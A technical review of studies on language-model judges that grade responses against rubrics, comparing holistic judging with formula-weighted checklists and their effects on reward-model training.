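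The basic test checks whether a judge gives the same verdicts when it sees criteria one at a time as when it sees them together. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations, each with up to ten criteria in this test. The open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of the criteria, but all verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. Random noise does not explain the differences, because the models agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a prompt with a different random seed.

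The other tests changed the order of the criteria, compared smaller and larger subsets of them, or added criteria from unrelated conversations. On ResearchQA, which has science questions scored from 0 to 4, the average shift in Qwen3-32B's scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria in the prompt to 0.36 with eight. In another example, Qwen3-14B scored an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when each criterion was in the prompt alone, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when the prompt had three criteria. These changes would cancel out in a sum unless the two criteria had different weights.

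Interference can make a summed score less accurate, because adding verdicts reduces error only if the errors are largely independent. Errors add up as cues do, so with ten criteria, raising the average correlation between errors from 0 to 0.3 makes the typical error in the total 1.9 times as large. Interference also makes checklists harder to revise, since adding or removing one item can change the verdicts on others.

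Asking about one criterion at a time removes this kind of interference but does not necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. The interference study had no human labels and used GPT-4.1's verdicts as a reference. Qwen3-32B agreed with them slightly more when it judged criteria separately (83.0%) than when it judged them together (81.5%), while Qwen3-8B agreed less when it judged them separately (72.9%) than together (77.3%).

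Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested both approaches against human labels. Three recent low-cost judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) gave 5,003 verdicts on nine sets of responses, first with one criterion per call and then with the whole rubric in view. They returned a separate verdict on each criterion both times. Across the 27 pairings of judge and response set, the difference in accuracy was reliably smaller than five points in 16, inconclusive in seven and clear in four. With the whole rubric in view, Luna and Gemini were about six points more accurate on learner essays, but Luna was 5.3 points less accurate on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini was 4.5 points less accurate on chatbot replies.

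Switching between the two modes changed individual verdicts much more than it changed accuracy. It changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Repeating an identical whole-rubric prompt on a sample of the responses changed 14%, 7% and 12%, so roughly half of the changes between modes were noise.

Huynh and colleagues found a much larger drop in agreement, from 0.46 to 0.17, when judges graded the criteria together. Their judges were much older models, which may be the main reason, although the tasks and prompts differed too. Grading each criterion in a separate call cost Rao and Callison-Burch between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much, even though it took five times as many calls.

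Training can also reduce interference. The interference study trained models to analyze each criterion in a long list as they would alone. For Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA, the share of responses with fully matching scores rose from 22% to 59%. On HealthBench, the same training made that model more consistent but lowered its agreement with GPT-4.1 from 77.3% to 73.1% when it judged all criteria together.

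### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

Disagreement between judges can be a sign that a rubric is unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether fixing the unclear parts makes judges more accurate. Five judges from three companies graded a sample of responses. An editor model, which was given no human ratings, then rewrote the clauses the judges had disagreed on most.

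On summaries of news articles, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did not detectably change their agreement with human experts (the difference in τ was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the same number of other clauses, chosen at random, did little to raise agreement among the judges. Agreement with the experts was slightly higher after the random rewrites (0.52) than after the disputed clauses were rewritten (0.49), but this gap could be due to chance. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

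An editor without human ratings cannot know which reading of an ambiguous clause the raters used, so rewriting the clause can move all the judges to the same wrong reading. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement among the judges to find unclear clauses and a small set of human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

They also split each original guideline into a list of smaller criteria and asked for an overall score with the list in view. This did not detectably improve agreement with people on the summaries or the dialogue. The original guidelines already described each quality, so this tested only the effect of dividing a standard further, which may help less than writing one down in the first place.

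Rao and Callison-Burch found similar evidence of shared errors. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. They also examined the cases where Jev, a cheap classifier that returns only probabilities, was most confidently wrong. The three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of these cases, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging, which Kuncel and colleagues recommended for human assessors, may therefore help less with model judges. The median of the three model judges never clearly beat the most accurate single judge.

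### Are models better at the parts than at the whole?

Dawes described people as good at coding information but bad at combining it. If models are similar, they should judge single criteria well, and a formula should combine those judgments better than the models do.

Model judges are only moderately accurate on individual criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch's three judges matched human labels on 76% to 79% of yes/no criteria for chemistry answers and 70% to 80% for medical replies. Judges also make some mistakes that a person seldom would. A response meets one HealthBench criterion only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. In Han and Kim's preliminary checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed this criterion, then marked the criterion as met. An error like this reverses the direction of the criterion, which does more damage than a poorly chosen weight.

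Adding up such verdicts does not always cancel their errors. Suppose a judge checks responses against seven criteria, each met by half of the responses, and 78% of its verdicts are right, with random errors. If the criteria are unrelated to each other, the judge's total has a correlation of only 0.56 with the true total, the same as a single verdict has with the truth. If the criteria correlate with each other at 0.3, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.75, because each verdict then carries some information about the other criteria. If they correlate at −0.1, it falls to 0.39. Responses to the same prompt that differ mainly in their tradeoffs are close to this last case, because doing better on one criterion tends to mean doing worse on another. Summing may therefore help least where a reward has to separate similar responses.

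*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a formula. The judges' task was to pick the better response in each of 620 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge questions where the right choice is known. In the direct method, the judge scores each response from 1 to 10. In the structured method, the judge compares the importance of explicit criteria two at a time, and a formula converts these comparisons into weights for a combined score. The paper also tests a blend of the two scores, which gives the structured score more weight when the judge's comparisons are consistent.

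| Judge | Direct score | Blend of both | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 77.0% | +7.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8% | 82.1% | +6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 84.1% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4% | 87.2% | −0.2 |

The gain shrinks as the judge's direct accuracy rises. Without blending, one version of the structured score raised the weakest judge's accuracy from 69.8% to 75.4%, but no version beat the strongest judge's direct score. This may be because a weak judge combines considerations badly, as Dawes would expect, while a strong one already weighs them well. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of how considerations are combined. The structured judge also does more work on each pair, blending two imperfect scores reduces noise whatever they contain, and a finer score breaks the ties that a ten-point scale often produces.

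Sorted by what counted as correct, the studies disagree less than their headlines do.

| What counted as correct | Task | Judges | Most accurate approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering everything in the reference | ASQA | Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1, Gemini Flash Lite | Checking the reference's claims |
| Not contradicting the reference | TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite, Sonnet 4.6 | Claim by claim, over a holistic label |
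| Experts' ratings in the same format | Following instructions | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B | Overall rating |
| Human scores | Essays | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B | Varies with the assignment |
| A known right choice | JudgeBench | Weaker judges | Weighted criteria blended with a direct score |
| A known right choice | JudgeBench | Strongest judge | No clear difference |

None of these experiments had a formula and a judge combine the same verdicts, so they don't settle the second half of Dawes's claim. The advantage of formulas may also be smaller for model judges than in the studies of people, where much of it came from consistent weighting. Much of the inconsistency in model judges is in the verdicts themselves, which can change with the order of the criteria or the presence of an unrelated one, and a formula that adds up the verdicts cannot remove it.

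## Experiments on how much the weights matter

In Dawes's datasets, equal weights were hard to beat without many cases from which to estimate better ones, but they are easier to beat on checklists that a language model grades. In several studies from 2026, other weights usually improved accuracy by one to five points, although changing the criteria or the judge often had a larger effect. Part of the problem with equal weights is that giving every criterion a weight of 1 does not make the criteria count equally.

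### Equal weights without equal influence

Fan and colleagues used two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.6-27B, to judge whether a response met each criterion. They scored each judgment as the model's log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A criterion's *reward gain* is the average score for responses that meet the criterion minus the average score for responses that do not. When the weights are equal, a criterion's influence on the total is proportional to its gain. On PointRubric, a dataset with the correct verdict for every criterion, Mistral-7B's gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

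Plain yes/no verdicts have the same problem. The gain for a criterion is the share of satisfying responses that the judge marks yes, minus the share of failing responses that it marks yes. The gain averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.37, though some of that spread is noise because the estimates come from small groups of responses. When the judge cannot tell whether a response meets a criterion, the gain is near zero and the criterion adds only noise to the total, whatever its weight.

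Suppose a checklist has $K$ criteria. Let $\Delta_k$ be the gain of criterion $k$ and $\bar\Delta$ the average gain. Let $Y_{ik}$ be 1 if response $i$ really meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, and let $S_i$ be the number of criteria it meets. The difference between two responses' rewards is then exactly

$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + E_{ij}$$

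The first term favors the response that meets more criteria. The sum is the effect of unequal gains, and $E_{ij}$ is the judge's remaining error. If three criteria have gains of 24, 9 and 9, the average gain is 14. A response that meets the two criteria with gains of 9 should beat one that meets only the criterion with a gain of 24, and the first term puts it ahead by 4.7. But the unequal gains subtract 6.7, so the response that meets only one criterion wins by 2. Mistral-7B's scores put 99.0% of pairs in the right order when unequal gains favored the better response, and 86.4% when they favored the worse one.

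Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion so that all gains were equal, and the rankings got worse, even though the rescaling used the correct verdicts, which a real system would not have. The share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% for Mistral-7B and, on a second dataset, from 37.0% to 22.0% for Qwen3.6-27B. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors on the criteria it is worst at judging. Unequal gains therefore help somewhat, because they give less influence to criteria about which the judge is unsure.

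Limiting extreme scores worked better. The researchers clipped every score to an interval estimated from the current group, which raised the two figures to 77.2% and 42.1%. They also trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 equally weighted criteria each. Its score on a writing benchmark, averaged over three runs, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with unclipped scores and to 52.2 with clipped ones. The weights were the same in both cases, so the 6.4-point gap came entirely from the scale on which the verdicts were summed.

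### Official and learned weights

Fan and colleagues then compared three sets of weights in ten settings, which combined two judges with five ways of converting the judge's scores before adding them. PointRubric's official weights are 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. The learned weights came from a small network trained on responses whose correct ranking was known.

In most of the paper, the correct ranking is based on how many criteria each response meets, which favors equal weights. For this comparison, it was based on the official weighted total, so the official weights should have had the advantage. But they raised the share of groups ranked entirely correctly in only four settings, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two, with changes from −1.0 to +1.7 percentage points. The published percentages imply about 521 groups, so the number ranked entirely correctly never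 changed by more than nine.

The official weights probably had so little effect because a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. If the judge already separates good and bad responses sharply on a hard criterion, tripling that criterion's weight can give it too much influence.

Learned weights can allow for this, since the network takes the judge's scores as input. They improved the ranking in nine of the ten settings, and in the tenth they ranked one fewer group correctly. The largest improvement, from 56.8% to 62.0%, was for Qwen3.6-27B's yes/no verdicts, but this may be more because the weights broke ties than because they captured the importance of each criterion. A group counts as correct only if every better response has a strictly higher reward, and equal weights on yes/no verdicts produce many ties, which fractional weights break. In the eight settings without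 yes/no verdicts, learned weights changed the result by −0.2 to +1.9 points. Replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B, while keeping equal weights and unconverted scores, improved it by 5.8 points.

### Minor criteria that outvote a major one

The correct ranking in that study is itself a weighted count of criteria, so the study cannot show whether the weights match what people value. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses benchmarks that record which of two responses is better. It begins with two cases in which equal weights pick the wrong one. In the first, a response that gets the capital of France wrong beats one that answers Paris, because the wrong response has a heading and a friendly closing. In the second, a response that explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer opening hours loses to a less informative one whose single recommendation satisfies three overlapping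 criteria.

Their method asks a model, for every pair of criteria, which one matters more for the prompt. The model sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times. If it is, the more important criterion should get $\alpha$ times the weight of the other. A matrix holds these ratios, and its principal eigenvector gives the weights that fit them best overall. If the answers contradict each other too much, for example by ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A, the model is shown its earlier reasons and compares all the pairs again.

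Suppose the checklist for the Paris question has three items, and the model rates correctness as more important than the heading and the closing, which it rates equally. With $\alpha = 3$, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The correct answer then scores 0.6 against 0.4, whereas with equal weights it scored one point against two.

The table shows how often each set of weights picked the better response, in percent. The criteria and verdicts were the same throughout.

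| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights assigned all at once | Weights from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 5.79% is relative. The gains over equal weights range from 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking a model to assign all the weights in one step hardly helped, as Dawes's view of human judges would suggest.

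Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the limit on contradictions separately for each benchmark, which may make the method look slightly better than it is. But every value of $\alpha$ they tried from 2 upward beat the strongest rival method on average over four of the benchmarks. The comparisons also used many input tokens, between 40,000 and 186,000 per prompt with GPT-4.1 as the weighting model, although the same weights apply to every response to that prompt.

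The weights had a larger effect in training. Yang and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, after adjusting for length.

| Policy | Before training | Equal weights | Weights from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
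| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 46.4 |

For all three models, switching from equal to pairwise weights improved results at least as much as training with equal weights had improved them over no training. This may be because several attempts by one policy are more likely to differ mainly in their tradeoffs between criteria than the pairs in a benchmark are, but the study did not measure how the criteria correlated within each group of attempts.

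### Better criteria or better weights

Many systems change the criteria and the weights together. *Recursive rubric decomposition* (RRD) does this, but *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also tested RRD's parts separately.

In RRD, a model first writes criteria based on the prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two responses meet a criterion, it is too coarse to separate them, so the model splits it into two narrower ones. One filter removes criteria that overlap with or contradict others. Another removes criteria that favor answers from Llama 3 8B over those from GPT-4o, a stronger model. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposed criteria. On JudgeBench, the average checklist grew from about seven criteria to about 20.

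The weights come from an upper bound on the probability that the total picks the wrong response. The bound is lowest when the weights $w$ maximize

$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

where $\mu$ records how strongly each criterion points toward the better response, and $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the criteria's errors. Without labels, nobody knows $\mu$. Shen and colleagues therefore assume that no criterion dominates and set the weights to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. This gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together.

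For example, the three bicarbonate criteria that cover the same calculation might correlate at 0.8 with each other, have the same spread as the dose criterion and be uncorrelated with it. Each would then get 0.62 times the weight of the dose criterion. Together they would count 1.86 times as much as the dose criterion, compared with three times under equal weights, so some double counting would remain.

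The bound depends on correlations between errors, but without labels the method can measure only correlations between verdicts. Two criteria may agree because they repeat each other or because both are good signs of quality, and the method reduces their weight either way.

The next table separates the two sources of improvement. PPE is a set of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot responses.

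| Judge and benchmark | No checklist | RRD criteria, equal weights | RRD criteria, correlation weights | Gain from the checklist | Gain from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 14.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1 | 71.2 | 73.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 57.4 | 61.1 | 64.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 66.9 | 68.2 | 70.9 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

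About four fifths of the best-known gain, GPT-4o's rise from 55.6% to 73.3% on JudgeBench, comes from the checklist. In the other three rows, the weights account for between 38% and 68% of the gain. The weights add a fairly steady 2.5 to 3.7 points, while the checklist's contribution varies greatly. JudgeBench had 350 pairs in this test, so 3.3 points is only about 12 pairs, but the PPE results are based on many more.

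The checklist's large gain for GPT-4o depended on which models wrote the sample responses. In the main test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four each. When GPT-4o wrote all the samples, the equal-weight checklist reached only 57.4%, barely better than no checklist. Much of the gain may therefore come from knowledge in Gemini's answers that ended up in the criteria. One JudgeBench question asks whether evidence of a student's reputation for dishonesty is admissible in court. A criterion on the final list requires the response to state that such evidence is admissible when character is directly at issue, which is nearly the wording of one of the ten answer options.

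A poor checklist can also lower accuracy by more than good weights can recover. When GPT-4o wrote criteria from the prompt alone, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 42.9%, almost 13 points lower than with no checklist.

### Holding the criteria and verdicts fixed

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found no consistent benefit from RRD's weights. They collected the verdicts once and combined them in four ways. The baseline was a sum weighted by importance scores from 1 to 5, which a model had given to each criterion. Switching to RRD's correlation weights lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with one judge and raised it by 0.3 with another. Adding up the scores through a tree of broader categories lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 1.7 points for the two judges, and combining the tree with correlation weights had about the same effect.

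The experiment has no equal-weight condition, so it doesn't show that weights don't matter. It shows that correlation weights are no better than importance scores, and both could still be better than equal weights. Results from Yang and colleagues support that reading. With criteria and verdicts held fixed, RRD's weights beat equal weights by 0.9 to 2.7 points on their six benchmarks, and importance levels of the kind Gunjal and colleagues used beat equal weights by 0.1 to 2.6 points. The two methods were within a point of each other on every benchmark, so comparing only those two would also have suggested that the choice of weights made no difference.

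Importance weights assigned by a model are less dependable in training. Shen and colleagues trained two policies with RRD's criteria, using equal, model-assigned and correlation weights. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, model-assigned weights did slightly worse than equal ones for both policies (80.6 against 81.3, and 68.0 against 68.6). On difficult medical conversations, they did slightly better. Correlation weights did best in all four comparisons, beating equal weights by 1.5 to 2.5 points.

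### Weights from the spread of ratings

When the same criteria apply to every prompt, researchers have enough data to study each one. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 70B rate the responses in 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule, they measured the *entropy* of the ratings, which is low if most responses get the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules whose ratings had higher entropy were less accurate at predicting which response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another, though each is based on only ten rules.

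ENCORE makes each rule's weight proportional to $e^{-H/2}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the rule's ratings. The adjustment is mild. A rule whose ratings are spread evenly over five levels gets about half the weight of a rule with 90% of its ratings at one level and 10% at another.

These weights raised accuracy on a safety benchmark from 85.5% to 88.5%, with most of the gain coming from one of its five tasks. With a different base model, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 83.1%. Random weights did worse than equal ones with the first model (84.2%), as in Dawes's studies, but better with the second (80.6%). That reversal may be due to chance, since each random-weight figure averages only three draws. Keeping just the five rules with the lowest entropy did worse than weighting all ten, so the less reliable rules also contained some useful information.

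Low entropy does not by itself show that a rule is good. A yes/no rule that approved every preferred response and rejected every other one would have the highest possible entropy and perfect accuracy. Li and colleagues offer a proof that training gives high-entropy rules negligible weight, but the proof assumes that such rules do not rate better responses higher, which is the point at issue. The pattern may hold only for these rules and this judge, so a developer should check it against some human preferences before relying on it.

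### When the weights decide the result

Yang, Shen and Li and their respective colleagues each tested their own weighting method, so the gains they report are probably somewhat too high. The official PointRubric weights, which the researchers testing them had not proposed, improved results by 0.1 points on average. Choosing good criteria usually matters more than weighting them. In Qian and colleagues' own system for writing checklists, removing the step that checks whether criteria are clear and relevant lowered scores by 14 points on one benchmark and by between 1.5 and 8.6 points on three others. No change in how they combined fixed verdicts lowered scores by more than 1.7 points.

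Equal weights do badly on long checklists with many overlapping items. When Shen and colleagues let RRD continue until it had rejected 20 proposals instead of 15, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%. With correlation weights, it fell only from 73.3% to 73.1%.

One of their examples shows how a checklist can drift from the user's request as it grows. A user asks for the shortest possible sales email for a website-speed service. The first checklist has seven criteria, including a 100-word limit, and the final one has 30. Only one of the 30 is mainly about brevity, while many of the others reward extra material, including case studies, statistics, an analogy and a description of the process. With equal weights, a long email with all of this would easily outscore the short one the user wanted. Deleting most of those criteria would be better than reweighting them.

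Weights also have limited power when one criterion should settle the matter. In the method of Yang and colleagues, if one criterion is more important than all the others and those are equal, its share of the total weight is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + K - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 3$, the decisive criterion carries 0.6 of the total weight on a list of three criteria but only 0.33 on a list of seven, so a response that gets the main point wrong can still win by 0.67 to 0.33 on the longer list. Raising $\alpha$ to 7 would prevent this on a list of seven but not on one of 20. A rule that makes the other points depend on the decisive criterion, such as all-or-nothing grouping, does not require a new ratio each time the list grows.

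## Training experiments that compare the two kinds of reward

A judge that ranks fixed pairs of responses accurately does not always train a good policy, so researchers also train copies of one model on different rewards and test the results. In most of these experiments, policies trained on written criteria did better than those trained on an overall rating alone. Only a few experiments compare a formula with a judge that sees the same criteria. In those, the judge has mostly done better, whereas Dawes found that formulas outperformed human judges.

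### What written criteria add to a plain rating

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO for 300 steps. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. One set of experiments used about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench for training and a separate 1,000 for testing. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria for each conversation. The table gives the test scores.

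| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist-guided overall score, model's criteria, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist-guided overall score, model's criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Checklist-guided overall score, physicians' criteria | 34.8% |

The rise from 23.9% to 35.9% combines the effects of using criteria and having a reference answer. Compared with the plain rating, showing the judge a reference answer without criteria raised the score by 7.8 points, and using criteria written without a reference answer raised it by 8.1. Criteria written from the reference answer scored 4.2 points higher than showing the judge that answer directly, so access to the right answer explains much of the gain but not all of it.

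Criteria written without a reference can still pass on knowledge from the model that wrote them, in this case o3-mini, a reasoning model. But Gunjal and colleagues also had other models write criteria without references. Training on criteria from the smallest, Qwen-7B-Instruct, still produced a policy that scored 31.9%, compared with 34.2% for GPT-4o's criteria, the best result. A 7B model is unlikely to have supplied many medical facts that GPT-4o-mini lacked, so most of the 8 points probably came from something else. The criteria may have made the judge check answers more carefully. They may also have pushed the policy toward thorough answers, which the physicians' checklists in the test reward.

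The benefit of the criteria was smaller in a second experiment, which used synthetic medical checklists and four different judges.

| Judge during training | Plain rating | Checklist-guided overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% |

The weakest judge gained the most, which fits the idea that a checklist makes up for poor judgment. But the gains do not shrink steadily with the judge's ability, since GPT-4o-mini gained more than the two middle judges. A test without training gave a clearer pattern. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved, had a model write a worse version of each, and asked judges of different sizes to score both. Criteria helped every judge prefer the approved answer, and they helped small judges most.

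Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy with only their four generic criteria as the reward, and it did worse than the policies trained on criteria written for each prompt.

Generic criteria can still help when they are combined with specific ones. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models to write research plans. Their grader used ten criteria describing what a plan for each research goal should contain, and seven general guidelines, such as giving a specific solution and overlooking no flaws. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of the guidelines, so a vague mention did not earn the point. The reward was the share of criteria met. Training a 4B model with this reward raised the share of criteria it met, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, from 12.0% to 29.7%. The model reached 20.9% when trained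 without the specific criteria and 19.8% when trained without the guidelines.

### The same judge with and without a checklist

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) better isolates the effect of naming criteria. Its method, *reinforcement learning from checklist feedback* (RLCF), uses no reference answers, and the same model writes the checklists and judges the responses, so a checklist can give the judge little new information.

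Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes the checklists and judges the responses. To write a checklist for an instruction, it reads responses of varying quality from four smaller models and lists the ways a response could fail. Each failure becomes a yes/no question with a weight from 0 to 100. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the two questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation. The model wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

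Showing the checklist writer some failed attempts made the checklists more useful. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, policies trained on these checklists met every constraint 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for policies trained on checklists written from the instruction alone. The two groups of policies did equally well on InFoBench, another test of instruction following.

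Training then has four steps:

1. The policy writes two responses to each instruction.
2. The judge scores each response on each question from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the researchers average the scores. If a short program can check the question exactly, such as whether a required word appears, its result of 0 or 100 is averaged with the judge's score.
3. A weighted average over the questions gives each response its summed score. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question.
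4. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) makes the higher-scoring response in each pair more likely relative to the other one.

DPO uses only the order of the two responses. The size of the gap between their scores can matter only in choosing which pairs to keep. Choosing pairs by the total score instead made almost no difference unless the researchers discarded most of the data.

The main comparison used the same judge with a nearly identical prompt and no checklist, again averaging 25 ratings. Other comparisons used two well-known reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM. The policy in every case was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the table, the FollowBench figure is the share of responses that meet every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the policy's response to another model's, adjusting for style and length respectively.

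| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

On InFoBench, the policy trained with the checklist scored 8 points higher than the one trained with the plain judge, which scored slightly lower than it had before training. The plain judge's ratings were also averages of 25 samples, so random variation between ratings cannot explain the gap by itself. For the checklist, averaging three scores per question worked about as well as averaging 25 on InFoBench, but using fewer than 25 gave less consistent gains on FollowBench.

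A likelier explanation is that the plain judge often failed to separate good responses from bad ones. For the Spanish greeting, it gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a garbled string of fragments from several languages. With the checklist, the same judge gave the translation 95.2 and the garbled string 0. The checklist had the judge assess one requirement at a time, so a generous overall impression had less influence on the score.

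The programs gave the checklist an advantage unrelated to naming criteria for a judge. Without the programs, the policy trained with the checklist still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points above the policy trained with the plain judge. A policy trained on the average of ratings for four general qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, scored 80.0 on InFoBench, about halfway between the policies trained with the plain judge and the full checklist.

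### Good trainers that are poor judges

The checklist beat both reward models on InFoBench and FollowBench, which check whether a response meets separate requirements. Skywork beat the checklist on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which compare responses on overall quality, but ArmoRM beat it only on AlpacaEval. On AlpacaEval, Skywork led the checklist by 4.4 points and ArmoRM led it by 1. Averaging the four general qualities scored 38.7 on AlpacaEval, also slightly above the checklist.

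The reward models also picked the better of two responses more often on RewardBench, a benchmark of labeled pairs. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| Category | Checklist score | ArmoRM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard chat | 80.7 | 76.8 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 71.4 | 90.5 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 88.5 | 97.3 | 98.1 |

ArmoRM was far more accurate than the checklist on safety and reasoning, but the policy trained with it followed instructions less well than the one trained with the checklist. A grader's accuracy on pairs of responses from many models is weak evidence of how well it separates two attempts by the same policy, or of which qualities it rewards when they differ.

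Combining a checklist with an overall rating can also work better than using either alone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested this on the newer RewardBench 2 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge. A checklist alone scored 77.0, an overall rating alone scored 80.0, and the two together scored 84.7. Adding checks run by code raised the combined score only to 85.1. The overall rating can catch faults that no criterion covers, and the checklist can catch a specific omission that barely changes the overall rating.

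OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) combined the two kinds of reward in training to teach models how to respond to unsafe requests. A language model judged whether simple statements about each response were true, such as that it contained an apology or was judgmental toward the user. A formula with fitted weights turned these judgments into a score, and the system added that score to the output of an ordinary reward model. The developers used the criteria for behavior they could describe precisely and left general helpfulness to the reward model.

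### When a judge combines the criteria

RLCF tests criteria and a formula together, so it cannot show which of them helped. Gunjal and colleagues kept the prompt-specific criteria and changed the method of combining them. Overall, the policy trained on the checklist-guided score did better than the one trained on the weighted sum. The researchers describe fixed sums as easier to control and interpret, but also brittle and hard to tune.

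In this experiment, naming the criteria helped, but replacing the judge's final judgment with a formula did not. If model judges resembled Dawes's experts, the formula should have done better. However, the two methods differ in more than how they combine the criteria. For the guided score, the judge can give partial credit, which yes/no verdicts do not allow, and it can mark a response down for a serious fault that is not on the list.

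The researchers chose one weight for each category by hand, which may have been part of the problem. An ablation with criteria from o3-mini suggests that the categories themselves helped little.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All criteria, with importance labels | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |
| Without pitfall criteria | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

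Dropping the labels did no harm. If the judge combined the criteria, as it did in the main HealthBench comparison, this is not evidence for using equal weights in a sum, because a judge without labels can still give more weight to the right dose than to a worked calculation. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score by 2.3 points, so the minor ones appear to have added some useful information.

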